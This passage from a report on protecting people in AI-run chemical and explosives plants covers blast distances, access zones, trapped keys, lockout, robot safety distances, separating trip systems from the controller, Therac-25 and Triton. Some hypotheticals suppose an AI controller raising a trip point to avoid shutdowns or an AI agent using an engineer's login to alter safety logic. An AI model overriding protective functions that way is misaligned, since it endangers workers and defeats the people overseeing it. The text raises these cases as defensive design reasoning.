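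The explosion also seriously injured a maintenance employee in a vehicle near the building, and six people in or near other buildings reported injuries. It damaged nine other buildings, destroyed cars about 250 feet away and threw one of the kettles more than 700 feet. People felt the blast 20 miles away, and AES put the property damage at about $4.3 million.

The formula fits these results fairly well. For 23,000 pounds, a car park 250 feet away is at about K9, the spacing between buildings on a production line. The kettle landed beyond the K24 distance of 683 feet, where the blast pressure would have been within the limit for remote operators. A person there could have survived the blast but been killed by the falling kettle.

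AES was within its own limits that morning, with 24,600 of the permitted 30,000 pounds and 16 of the permitted 50 people in Building 602. The weight limit was meant to protect other buildings, and nobody outside Building 602 died. For the people inside, 24,600 pounds was in practice as dangerous as 30,000.

### Who could have been elsewhere

The CSB used surveillance footage to work out what the ten operators on the day shift were doing before the explosion, and listed the tasks of the other six people. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions, not a CSB finding. The inference assumes that packing, offices, shift handover, boiler work and the warehouse had been in other buildings.

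| People | Task | Elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pouring molten explosive | No |
| 1 | Managing the upstairs kettles | No |
| 2 | Setting up tubes for pouring | No |
| 1 | Operations manager who helped with production | No |
| 1 | Day-shift supervisor | Probably not |
| 2 | Removing solid charges from their fixtures and packing them | Only if both tasks had moved |
| 1 | Repacking the previous day's charges | Yes |
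| 1 | Wrapping pallets | Yes |
| 1 | Operations manager with an office in the building | Yes |
| 1 | Night-shift supervisor finishing the handover | Yes |
| 1 | Maintenance technician, probably working on the boiler system | Yes |
| 1 | Clerk handling goods in the warehouse | Yes |

Six of the sixteen would have been elsewhere, or eight if the work of removing the solid charges had also been moved. Who died also depended on timing. Five night-shift operators had left 10 to 45 minutes before the explosion, and a manager was on the way to the building.

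A separate building would have saved the six only if it was far enough away. At the K9 distance, a packing building would have stood about 260 feet from the kettles, only slightly farther than the cars that were destroyed. It would have needed to be about 700 feet away, or closer with strong walls or with much less explosive in the pouring building. Even then, the packers would have been working beside finished charges that could explode.

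Moving the offices, the handover and the warehouse is easier to justify, because the people involved did not need to be near explosives. The boiler supplied steam for the kettles, which limited where it could go, but a pipe could have carried the steam some distance. Any remaining boiler work in the building could have waited for the weekend, when production normally stopped.

That leaves eight to ten people whose work kept them beside the explosives. Only remote operation or a smaller quantity could have protected them, and it would have had to be a very small quantity to help someone holding a jug of molten explosive. An AI-run plant could in principle automate the pouring and leave those rooms empty. But an automated plant tends to keep people like the supervisor finishing a report and the technician at the boiler, and its designer could easily put their rooms in the same building as the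 explosives for convenience.

### What investigators have said since

The CSB had not determined the cause in March 2026, and its case page, *Accurate Energetic Systems Fatal Explosion*, still described the investigation as ongoing in July. Whatever the cause, the clerk in the warehouse had no reason to be in the same building.

In April 2026, the Tennessee Occupational Safety and Health Administration (TOSHA) finished its own inspection. It cited the company for 100 violations, 59 of them wilful, with penalties of $3,133,900, according to Broderick's *$3 million in penalties issued to AES following six-month TOSHA investigation*. TOSHA's *Statement Regarding Tennessee OSHA’s Investigation into Accurate Energy Systems* (2026) describes this as the agency's highest total penalty ever.

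Several of the findings concern separation. CBS News' *Dozens of safety violations found at Tennessee munitions factory* quotes the inspectors as finding "excessive personnel, unnecessary occupancy" and far more explosive material than the work needed. They also found that AES had raised the building's limits on weight, staff and visitors "without documented basis". The company's chief executive disputes the findings. TOSHA was assessing compliance and did not set out to establish what caused the explosion.

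The inspectors' complaint closely matches what the U.S. Department of Energy calls the cardinal principle of explosives safety, which is to expose the fewest people for the least time to the smallest amount of explosive that allows safe and efficient work. The Department's rules do not bind a private company like AES, but they show what its limits lacked. A limit based on distance gives the most a building may hold without endangering its neighbours. The work may need far less, and someone has to set a separate limit based on that need.

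*Explosives Maker Accused of Neglecting Safety to Meet Pentagon Contract* reports a related allegation in a lawsuit by victims' families. The complaint cites a document from the TOSHA investigation about a kettle that boiled over 53 days before the explosion. After the boil-over, a production manager proposed maximum quantities, and the company approved three of four revised instructions. The fourth, which contained the operating limits, allegedly remained a draft.

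WKMS's *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion* (2026), published on the first anniversary of the explosion, found no new federal or state regulations. It also reported that federal regulators treat explosives manufacturing as a "low hazard" industry when deciding which workplaces to inspect. A plant owner therefore shouldn't assume that a building's limits are sound just because no inspector has objected to them.

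### Control rooms that stood too close

On 12 November 2024, a reactor burst at a Givaudan factory in Louisville, Kentucky, a plant run by people that made caramel colouring for food. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026), the sugar ingredient in the 2,500-gallon reactor began to decompose in a runaway reaction. The explosion killed two workers in an unreinforced control room about 40 feet away, seriously injured three others, and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage to the plant and its surroundings.

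The reactor's pressure relief system was not suited to this kind of reaction. The CSB's chairman explains in Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) that Givaudan had not recognised the danger. The same gap in knowledge weakened both safeguards, because engineers who don't think a reactor can run away will fit a small relief valve and see no reason to strengthen the room next door.

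At 40 feet, the K24 formula would permit less than five pounds of high explosive. The comparison is rough because a bursting vessel behaves differently from an explosive charge, but few engineers would put people that close to a large reactor if they believed it could explode.

The CSB also raised the issue of location after an explosion killed two people at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania in August 2025. Slides from an early 2026 meeting (CSB, 2026) include a recommendation to address facility siting hazards with the methods in industry guidance. Facility siting is the study of which occupied buildings a fire, explosion or gas release could reach. Investigators were still testing equipment from the site and examining the company's use of cast iron parts at the time of the meeting.

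The final report, issued in August 2026, recommended written procedures for flushing gas valves, according to Associated Press' *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (2026). Such procedures guard against one cause of a blast, whereas moving or strengthening an occupied building would also help against others.

### When the process outgrows its barrier

A barrier is designed for a particular event, such as the explosion of a certain weight of explosive or the impact of a certain fragment. In two British accidents during remotely operated explosives work, the actual event differed from the one the barrier was designed for. Neither operation used AI.

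One accident was the propellant fire described earlier, which injured operators in their control room after the factory had moved to more energetic materials. In the other, a firework ignited while a remote press was compacting it. The explosion drove half of the heavy metal die through the barrier between the press and the operator, who was killed. A barrier that withstands the expected pressure can still let a heavy piece of metal through, so the designer also has to consider what fragments the equipment could throw if it breaks.

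A company can also raise the written limit before anyone notices an increase in practice. The U.S. Department of Labor cited the ammunition maker AMTEC after an explosion killed two employees at its factory in Perry, Florida. The company had raised the limit for flash powder in or near its blast booths from 200 to 500 grams without the procedures for reviewing such a change. In the open, two and a half times as much powder would need about 36% more distance, but a booth's size is fixed, so its walls have to withstand the whole increase in the blast.

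An AI planner could cause a similar mismatch without adding any weight. In the pilot plant from the previous section, a full charge of 20 kg of liquid B releases 20,000 kJ as it reacts. TNT releases about 4,200 kJ per kilogram, so if all that heat went into a blast, it would equal about 4.8 kg (10.5 pounds) of TNT, which has a K24 distance of 53 feet. A real vessel burst would turn only part of the heat into blast, so a technicians' room 55 feet away, with a wall to stop fragments, looks reasonable.

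Now suppose the planner, searching for a higher yield, replaces B with another liquid that releases three times as much heat per kilogram. By the same calculation, the K24 distance is now 76 feet, and the room is at about K17. The vessel could also burst at a higher pressure and throw heavier pieces than the wall was built to stop. A check of the usual settings would not find a problem, because the weights, the temperature and the feed rate are unchanged.

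Existing rules might not catch this either. When risk increases, the U.S. Department of Energy requires a new site plan if the weight of explosive goes up, the building undergoes a major modification, or the step needs a higher level of protection. The new recipe uses the same weight in the same building, so only the last condition could apply, and only after someone had reassessed the step.

The approved range for the pilot plant therefore needs limits based on the barrier's design, including the total heat a batch can release and the highest pressure the vessel could reach. People should get those figures from measurements, because a planner that underestimates a reaction will also underestimate the barrier that reaction needs. Equipment can easily prevent the substitution. If the feed pump is permanently connected to a tank of B and the robot cannot reach the connection, the planner cannot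 put another liquid in the reactor even if it proposes one.

An owner who wants to use an old building for such work may not know what its walls can withstand. The CBI Explosives Industry Group says that the strength of reinforced concrete depends on the steel hidden inside it. A magnetic survey can show roughly where the bars are, but engineers have to cut into the concrete to learn their exact size. They also test samples of the concrete and dig down to the foundations. Until then, the designer should assume the wall gives no protection and rely on distance.

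## Zones and the control of entry

A wall or a distance protects people only while they stay on the safe side of it. The designer therefore has to mark out the dangerous area and control who enters it and when. Safety engineers call such an area a zone, meaning that one set of rules applies throughout it because of the hazard it contains. (Parts of a computer network can be zones too, but those come later.)

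### What different trades base their zones on

| Trade | What defines the zone | Levels | What is allowed when nobody is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable vapours | How often the air contains an explosive mixture | Zone 0: constantly or for long periods. Zone 1: occasionally in normal work. Zone 2: rarely and briefly | Nothing extra, as the limits on sparks and hot surfaces still apply |
| Biology laboratories | The organism and the work done with it | Biosafety levels 1 to 4 | Automated work, with all containment still running |
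| Robot cells | The robot's reach, plus the distance a person could cover before it stops | Inside or outside | Movement at full speed |
| Autonomous mining | Where driverless vehicles may move | Inside or outside | Normal driving on assigned routes |

Emptying a room does not stop a spark from igniting flammable vapour, and a dangerous organism can escape from an empty laboratory. In a robot cell or a mine, the main hazard is movement, which injures only people who are in its way.

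One room in an AI-run plant can have both kinds of hazard. In the pilot plant, the drying room is a vapour zone and also holds a remote step. The AI controller may start the dryer once the last technician has left, but it still must not send in a mobile robot with an ordinary electric motor, because the motor could produce a spark.

Engineers also assign vapour zones on the assumption that the plant is running more or less as intended. An engineer might put the drying room in zone 2 if nitrogen is flowing and the condenser is working. But the worst command from the ranking, heating with the nitrogen off and the outlet open, would make that assumption false. The zone 2 classification is therefore valid only if something the controller cannot alter prevents that command. Otherwise the room needs electrical equipment suitable for frequent vapour.

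### Roads, lights and doors

For remote explosives work, the U.S. Department of Energy requires each site either to keep people out while the step runs or to stop the step when someone enters. The site may use administrative controls, engineered controls or both. The 2019 standard then lists specific measures, some mandatory and some advisory:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Block the roads around the building | Mandatory |
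| Mark the corridors leading to the room and put barriers across them | Mandatory |
| Show with lights or similar devices that a remote step is under way | Mandatory |
| Interlock the equipment with the access doors | Advisory |
| Watch the room, where practical, so that people can see its condition before entering | Advisory |
| Consider sound monitoring and video recording | Advisory |

A site that wants to leave out a mandatory measure needs an exemption from the head of the Department's local office. The contractor's own management can waive an advisory measure if it records the reason and the protection it will use instead. A contractor can therefore leave out the door interlock on its own authority but needs an exemption to leave out the warning light.

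That order of priority makes some sense where trained operators start every step and can check the corridor first, but it suits an AI controller badly. A warning light can keep a technician from entering, but it doesn't stop the controller from starting the step when the technician is already inside. An AI-run plant should require the door interlock and use the light as an addition.

British guidance puts more weight on physical barriers. The CBI Explosives Industry Group says that preventing access during the critical period is essential, and it wants barriers wherever possible. It also recommends wiring electrical monitoring devices, such as cameras and infrared detectors, so that work cannot begin unless they are on. The monitoring then acts as a permissive, a condition that must be true before the next step may start.

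The Group wants monitoring so that someone can correct a fault or make an emergency stop. If nobody is watching the screen at night, a camera only provides a record for investigators. An infrared detector wired to stop the step would be more useful.

### Trapped keys

The CBI Explosives Industry Group recommends a trapped-key system for the entrances, which it calls a "captive key". Each gate has a lock, as does the equipment's power switch. The keys move between the locks in a fixed order, so nobody can open a gate while the power is on or restore the power while a gate is open.

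On the pilot plant, with a fence around the reactor and several gates, it could work like this:

1. A technician turns off the switch for the feed pump and the heater, which allows the switch key to come out.
2. The technician puts that key into an exchange box at the fence. The box holds it and releases the gate keys.
3. A gate key opens a gate and stays trapped in the lock until someone closes and locks the gate again.
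4. After the work, the technician locks the gate and returns every gate key to the box.
5. The box releases the switch key, and the technician can turn the power back on.

No command from the AI controller can turn the pump on while the switch key is in the box. The Group allows the system to cut either the power or the control signal. Cutting the power is better here, because a control signal might reach the pump by another route. The cooling water needs its own supply, or entering the zone would stop the cooling.

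A spare key in a supervisor's drawer defeats the system, as does a fence that people can climb. One technician could also lock the gate and return the keys while another was still behind the reactor. A common remedy is to have each person who enters carry a personal key. The box cannot release the switch key until every personal key is back.

A removed switch key proves that the power is off, but the vessel may still be dangerous. The exchange box could hold the gate keys until separate sensors show that the vessel is cool and free of pressure. Both sensors would still give normal readings if the vessel were cold and full of unreacted B. To rule that out, the technician needs to check how much B has gone in, using a meter that the controller cannot alter.

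### Searching before the start

Locked gates also do not show that the zone is empty. At particle accelerators, where radiation can kill anyone left in the tunnel, a person searches the area first. The searcher walks a fixed route, presses a button at each checkpoint to prove that they went there, and then locks the door from outside. An alarm then sounds early enough for anyone the search missed to reach an emergency stop before the beam starts. If a door opens later, the search no longer counts.

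This suits a plant that runs all night, because one search can cover many batches. The evening technician searches the pilot plant on the way out, and the controller can then run until morning as long as every gate stays shut. If a gate opens during the night, the next batch has to wait until a person searches again. (Restarting with nobody on site has further difficulties, covered later.) A camera check should not count as a search, because a technician kneeling behind the dryer may be out of view.

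Setting up equipment often requires someone to be inside the zone with the power on. The CBI Explosives Industry Group advises arranging the controls so that, during this work, people can calibrate equipment near the explosives but the full sequence cannot run. In an AI-run plant, a key switch could disconnect the controller and let the technician move the equipment only one slow step at a time.

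### When someone enters during a run

A robot arm can stop in a fraction of a second, so stopping it when someone enters is a reasonable form of protection. Stopping on entry doesn't work for the pilot plant's reaction, because shutting off the feed leaves the B already in the vessel, and shutting off everything would also stop the cooling.

The reactor's gates should therefore stay locked throughout the run. If someone gets in anyway, the protective function should stop the feed and the heating, keep the cooling on and sound an alarm telling the person to leave. The gates must always open from the inside, in case the search missed somebody.

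### How far from the robot

For decades, designers of robot cells have worked out how far a light curtain or scanner must be from the danger with a formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance. K is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, usually 850 mm for an outstretched arm. If T is 0.5 seconds, S is 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm.

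If the designer replaces the scanner with an AI vision system that takes 0.3 seconds longer to recognise a person, the person walks another 480 mm before being recognised, and S grows to 2,130 mm. For a robot with a reach of 2 metres, the circular area that people must stay out of grows from about 42 to 54 square metres.

These figures need a correction, because ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) has replaced the 2010 edition from which this version of the formula comes. The new formula, as explained in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, is:

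S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS replaces the old C. Z is a new allowance for things like measurement errors and worn brakes, so 1,650 mm is now the distance before adding Z.

*3D detection zone* (2026), from Germany's statutory accident insurance body, DGUV, applies the new formula to a camera or scanner mounted above a robot. In its examples, T is 0.3 seconds, and Z includes 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position plus the size of the smallest object the device reliably detects. The last two columns below extend the same calculation to slower systems.

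| Smallest object detected | Reach allowance | S at 0.3 s | S at 0.5 s | S at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 1,293 mm | 1,773 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm | 1,770 mm | 2,250 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm | 1,900 mm | 2,380 mm |

A device that detects 55 mm objects can detect an upper arm, so the designer only has to allow for a forearm and hand reaching past it. This shortens the required distance by 477 mm compared with the 70 mm device. But if the finer image takes 0.3 seconds longer to process, the delay adds 480 mm, which cancels the reduction.

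The formula also assumes that the system detects the person. More floor space can compensate for a slow system, but a system that fails to recognise someone crouching in a dark coat may not stop the robot at any distance. The camera systems that ISO lists use either a fixed reference pattern or stereo vision, so they can react to any sufficiently large object in the wrong place without having to identify it as a person.

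An AI vision system's delay can also vary from one image to the next. Pilz says engineers measuring T use the highest of ten measurements. This is reasonable for a brake. But if one image in a thousand takes much longer to process, ten measurements have only about a 1% chance of including a slow one, while a camera taking 30 images a second would produce one roughly every 33 seconds. The designer should use a maximum delay that the hardware enforces, and the robot should stop if no result arrives in time.

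If the robot moves around, the distance it covers before stopping also counts. For example, a wheeled robot is driving towards someone at 1,000 mm per second. Its safety system responds in 0.2 seconds and its brakes take another 0.3 seconds to stop it, so it travels 350 mm before it stops. This raises the original 1,650 mm to 2,000 mm before Z is added.

### Replacing the fence with detection

ISO's distance formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or thrown material, fumes and gases, though a fence might stop some of these. A detection zone 1,650 mm from the pilot plant's reactor would not protect anyone if the vessel burst. For that hazard, the designer needs the blast distances and barriers already described.

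People can get past a sensor even when it guards against ordinary robot movement. The 2024 edition tightened the rules for light grids, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. A safety consultant interviewed in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) says the lowest beam may now be no more than 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm, to stop people crawling under. Beams may be at most 400 mm apart, to stop people climbing through. The top beam must still be at 900 mm, so a grid needs at least three beams.

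A camera zone has a similar gap at the bottom, because a zone that reached the floor would register the floor as an obstacle. DGUV also found that cautious workers kept an extra distance from these zones, while others accepted setting off the sensor if this did not slow the work much. It recommends fitting the zone as closely to the hazard as possible, so that people have less reason to bypass it. Floor markings combined with warning areas helped prevent accidental entries.

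A light grid at the edge of the protected space no longer detects someone who is completely inside, so the machine could restart with them beside it. ISO requires extra protection against this, and the designer must calculate whether the person could reach the reset button, since they might then restart the machine while still inside.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 2 of the standard ISO 10218, covers the whole robot cell and replaced a 2011 edition. It has requirements for guarding the perimeter, preventing people from becoming trapped inside, and protecting them from an unexpected start or restart. These apply during programming, maintenance and repair as well as normal running. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. According to SICK's *More safety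 for humans and machines*, part 1 also divides robots into two classes, because a large industrial arm is far more dangerous than a small one built to work near people.

When detection replaces the fence, the standard calls the method "speed and separation monitoring". The system tracks where people are and slows, redirects or stops the robot to keep the required distance. A binding annex sets out how to calculate that distance. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements. These matter more without a fence, because someone outside the building could remove the protection by changing a monitored distance.

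The 2025 edition also emphasises the whole robot application, which includes the task program and the objects the robot handles. The standard covers industrial robots in general, but this emphasis matters for AI control because an AI planner changes the application that people assessed if it writes a new task program or gives the robot a knife instead of a sponge. As with the approved range for the pilot plant's recipes, a designer can leave the planner some freedom by fixing the robot's maximum speed, reach and permitted tools in safety functions that the task program cannot change.

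### Driverless trucks in mines

Autonomous haulage in open-pit mines applies the same ideas over several square kilometres. Driverless trucks carry ore along surveyed routes that a central program assigns. This is mostly ordinary automation, not control by a learned system. The industry calls the area where the trucks may drive themselves an autonomous operating zone. Signs, barriers or gates mark its boundary, and the control system holds a matching digital map.

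The zone is rarely empty, because people still have to operate the excavators, water the roads and repair equipment. They normally enter in vehicles that broadcast their position, so the control system can keep the trucks clear of them. Before anyone can walk in part of the zone, that part must be closed to the trucks.

The distances are far greater than in a robot cell. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If it takes one second to respond and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 62 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking, it needs about 110 metres.

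Two collisions in Western Australia, where mining companies introduced these trucks early, show the benefit and the limits of the arrangement. In 2014, an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water cart, and the two collided. The state's mine safety regulator found that the water cart's driver had not known the truck was going to turn. In 2019, two autonomous trucks collided at the Jimblebar iron ore mine after heavy rain. Nobody was in either truck, so the accident damaged only equipment.

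No fence protects a tracked vehicle inside the zone, so its driver depends on accurate positions, a working radio link and knowledge of where each truck will go next. A mine can reduce that dependence by closing a section of road while the water cart is on it, though it loses some production. Two collisions cannot show how dangerous the zones are overall. A regulator would have to compare injuries with the hours people spent inside, because a mine could reduce its injuries by sending fewer people in.

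### A nitrogen box at Argonne

A laboratory can sometimes make the zone so small that nobody can enter it. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, used to search for solvents that keep battery chemicals stable. A robot fills plastic plates with up to 384 tiny samples each. Two instruments measure how the samples change colour, and machine learning helps choose what to test.

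The instruments stand in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for reaching inside. It contains nitrogen because air ruins the samples. In an earlier trial, the team sealed the plates with film and measured them outside the box, but air leaked in and bleached the samples from the top down. With two instruments in nitrogen, the laboratory could test 768 samples a week.

The quantities are also small. One of the plates holds 82 microlitres in each of its 384 wells, about 31 millilitres in total.

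However, the box is there to protect the chemistry from air, and it shields people only incidentally. The paper describes no interlocks, entry rules or gas alarms, so it is not evidence of how well such controls work. It does report that a misaligned robot accidentally picked up a plate while trying to draw liquid from another container, and the team concluded from this that safety checks matter.

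A larger nitrogen enclosure would add a suffocation hazard. Nitrogen has no smell and displaces oxygen, so a person who walks into a room full of it can collapse without warning. In the pilot plant, a leak from the filter or the dryer could fill a small room, so entry controls there should measure oxygen as well as check that the machinery has stopped.

The Argonne laboratory also needed a lot of manual work. People obtained and prepared about 150 chemicals. Robertson and colleagues warn that faster automation can create more low-skilled tasks and tire the staff who do them. In a plant with larger equipment, some of those tasks would take people into the zone.

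### Deaths in zones that should be empty

Most people who enter a dangerous zone do so to get the work moving again. A part jams, a sensor gives a false reading or a filter blocks, and someone goes in to fix it. Even if the machine has stopped, it may still have power and restart when it receives a signal.

In 2016, a production line stopped at the Ajin USA car-parts factory in Alabama, and a 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. The accident involved ordinary automation, not AI. The federal workplace safety regulator found that the company had failed to make workers cut off and lock the power before going in. In 2020, the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over that failure.

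People also die doing work that nobody has authorised. The CBI Explosives Industry Group describes an explosion in Britain that killed several people during such work inside the exclusion zone of a remote explosives operation. Its brief account doesn't explain why they were there or whether the gates had interlocks. The operation's distances and walls could not protect them because they were inside the area that was supposed to be empty.

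An AI controller could make such entries more dangerous. A technician who is used to a machine with a fixed sequence may know which movement comes next, but a planner can change the order of the work overnight. It might also clear the fault itself while the technician is reaching into the equipment, by retrying the step or choosing another route. Telling the controller that someone is inside helps only if the message arrives and the controller acts on it correctly.

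### Isolation and lockout

The remedy is to disconnect every source of energy (isolation) and lock it off (lockout) before anyone goes in. Each person puts their own padlock on the switch or valve and keeps the key, so nobody else can restore the energy while they are inside.

Suppose the pilot plant's filter jams. The technician closes the nitrogen valve by hand and locks it, then turns off the electrical switch for any moving parts and locks that too. The technician releases the pressure still in the filter to a safe place outdoors and checks that the gauge reads zero. Finally, the technician tries to start the filter from the control panel to confirm that it doesn't start. If a second person comes to help, they add a second padlock.

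Lockout covers hazards that trapped keys can miss. The keys cut off only the energy sources that the designer connected to them, while the technician also has to deal with stored pressure, a raised load or a hot surface. Trapped keys still work when a tired technician would rather skip the lockout procedure, so the pilot plant should have both.

People skip lockout because it takes time. If the filter jams six times a night and takes 15 minutes to isolate each time, the plant loses an hour and a half a night to isolation, even though each jam may take only seconds to clear. A filter that jams less often, or a tool that clears it from outside the fence, would remove the temptation to skip lockout in a way that more training will not.

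A technician called out at night may also be alone. For explosives work, the U.S. Department of Energy forbids anyone to do a job alone if it carries a high risk of serious injury, and requires quick and easy communication with other employees. A plant that has removed its operators should apply the same rule to its technicians and leave the jam until a second person arrives. The AI controller can delay the batch if the material in the vessel is safe to leave.

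## Protective functions the AI controller cannot change

Locked gates and padlocks protect a technician who enters the zone. When the reaction runs with nobody inside, the plant still needs a protective function to stop the reaction if the AI controller gives a bad command. This function is reliable only if the controller cannot change, delay or disable it.

### Two systems on one reactor

Chemical plants and refineries normally have two sets of instruments. The basic process control system continually adjusts the plant to keep it at its intended settings. The safety instrumented system carries out the protective functions. It does nothing most of the time, and engineers call it a trip when it acts. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It covers ordinary automation, and under its division between the two systems, an AI controller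 would be part of the basic process control system.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, gives the standard's reasons for separating the safety system from the control system. Separation reduces the number of faults that can disable both. It also lets engineers change the control system without disturbing the safety system, which they change far less often. And an assessor can check a trip without analysing the whole control system.

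These reasons are stronger when the controller is an AI system. A planner may change the process every night, and nobody can check a large neural network the way an engineer checks a page of control logic. An assessor can judge the trip without understanding the network if the trip doesn't depend on it.

The Association says engineers should consider separation for the sensors, the logic, the wiring and the final control elements, which are the valves and switches that act on the process. Suppose the pilot plant has a trip that stops the feed of B, turns off the heater and opens the cooling fully at 70 °C:

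| Part | Used by the AI controller | Used by the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One thermometer in the reactor | A second thermometer in its own pocket |
| Logic | The control computer | A relay or a small safety controller |
| Final elements | Feed pump, heater setting, cooling control valve | A spring-closed feed valve, a heater cut-off switch, a bypass around the cooling valve |
| Power | The control system's supply | A separate supply, whose loss also causes a trip |
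| Data | May read the trip's status | Accepts no commands or settings from the controller |

The trip needs its own feed valve because the fault may be in the control computer. If the power fails, a spring closes this valve and stops the feed.

If the controller runs the pump at full speed into a hot vessel, the batch takes about a minute to warm from 60 to 70 °C. If a valve closes ten seconds after that, the batch reaches around 72 °C, safely below the solvent's boiling point of 80 °C.

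This trip would not prevent the cold-feed accident. At 70 °C, about 1.6 kg of unreacted B is enough to make the batch boil, and a vessel filled cold may hold 20 kg. Closing the feed valve removes none of it. So the plant also needs an interlock that keeps the feed valve shut whenever the trip's own thermometer reads below 55 °C.

### How closely to connect them

The 61508 Association describes several ways to build the control and safety systems. In an air-gapped design, they have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link between them. In an integrated design, the controllers are separate but share a network and perhaps a workstation. In a common design, one controller runs both the control and safety programs.

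The Association does not rule out the common design. It says the design may have advantages but warns that it may need significant extra measures. It also says all these designs come with third-party certification. A buyer therefore can't tell from a certificate how separate the two systems are.

For an AI-run plant, the interfaced design with a link that carries data only out of the safety system seems best. A shared workstation normally has access protection against accidental changes to the safety program. That may be enough to stop a careless engineer, but an AI agent with an engineer's login could change the program deliberately while trying to clear an alarm.

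The Association also warns that the same team may engineer and maintain both systems, and recommends separate teams and test procedures. The same caution should apply to AI models that write code. If one model writes both the control program and the trip logic, the same error about the reaction could end up in both.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with a layers of protection analysis. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes the idea as adding another layer in case one fails to deal with the hazard. Engineers multiply how often the process needs protection, called the demand rate, by each layer's chance of failing.

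Suppose the AI controller overfeeds the pilot plant's reactor dangerously once a year. The temperature trip fails 1 time in 100, provided someone tests it regularly. Behind it is a relief system, which vents the vessel when the pressure gets too high and also fails 1 time in 100. The chance that the vessel bursts is then:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 per year

If the AI can move the trip point, it may already have raised the limit to 90 °C, perhaps because shutdowns were reducing production. The trip might still work on most nights, but nobody can say how often, so the assessor gives it no credit. Only the relief system remains, and the estimate becomes 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times worse than if the AI could not change the trip point.

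The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. But a crust of solid from the reaction could coat the trip's thermometer and block the relief pipe at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, both layers fail together on 1 demand in 1,000. Each also fails separately on 9 demands in 1,000, so the total is:

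0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900

| Case, with one demand a year unless stated | Chance of a burst per year |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI can move the trip point | 1 in 100 |
| A tenth of failures common to both layers | About 1 in 900 |
| The same, with a third layer that shares the weakness | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent layers, but one demand a month | About 1 in 800 |

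A third protective layer adds almost nothing if the same crust can disable it. The owner would do better to prevent the crust or to add a layer that never touches the reaction mixture. An AI controller could even cause the crust, for example by running the batch at a lower temperature to save energy, so that powder comes out of solution and settles on both devices.

The last row is only approximate, because IEC 61511 uses a different calculation when demands come more than once a year. AI controllers have no failure record from which to estimate the demand rate, so it is safer to make some demands impossible. The cooling jacket can remove 3 kW, which is the heat produced by feeding about 10.8 kg of B an hour. If the owner replaces the pump with one that cannot deliver more than 10 kg an hour, the controller can no longer overheat a hot vessel by feeding too fast while the cooling works. The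 interlock is still needed in case the controller feeds B into a cold vessel.

### Credit for the control system itself

IEC 61511 gives little credit to limits within the control system itself, such as a maximum feed rate set in software. Control Global, a trade magazine, explained in 2007 that the control system may not perform a safety function of integrity level 1 or higher. Level 1, the lowest grade, covers functions that reduce risk by a factor of at least ten.

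The consultancy Kenexis says the standard caps the control system's credit at a factor of 10 and allows it to count at most twice in one accident scenario. A software limit on the AI controller's own computer should get no credit if that computer may have given the bad command. Kenexis also points out that a standby control computer doesn't count as redundancy, because it runs the same program and could give the same bad command.

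### Therac-25: interlocks moved into software

The Therac-25 was a 1980s radiotherapy machine that ran on ordinary software, with an operator at a keyboard. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. Without the target in place, the strong beam would give a patient a massive overdose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. In an investigation published in 1993, Leveson and Clark Turner counted six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died from their injuries.

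One of the faults was in a check on the position of the turntable that held the target. The software skipped this check when a counter was zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the program but could only count to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a certain key at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

Another fault in the Therac-25's software appeared when operators corrected their typing quickly. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The comparison is unusually direct because the two machines shared a software error but differed in their protection.

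The company's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. An assessor should be suspicious of any similarly tiny estimate of the chance that an AI controller will give a bad command. After the accidents, the company added hardware that could shut off the beam without relying on the software.

### Triton: a safety controller within reach

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malicious software that investigators named Triton. No AI was involved in the attack.

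The plant had a separate safety system, but the intruders reached it through an engineering workstation connected to the plant's wider network. The controllers had a key switch to block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. Nobody was hurt, and the intrusion was discovered when some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

Separate controllers did not provide real separation, because someone on the network could rewrite them. An AI agent with access to the same workstation could have done the same. A key switch defends well against both because no network command can turn it, but only if staff lock it again after each change and keep the key elsewhere.

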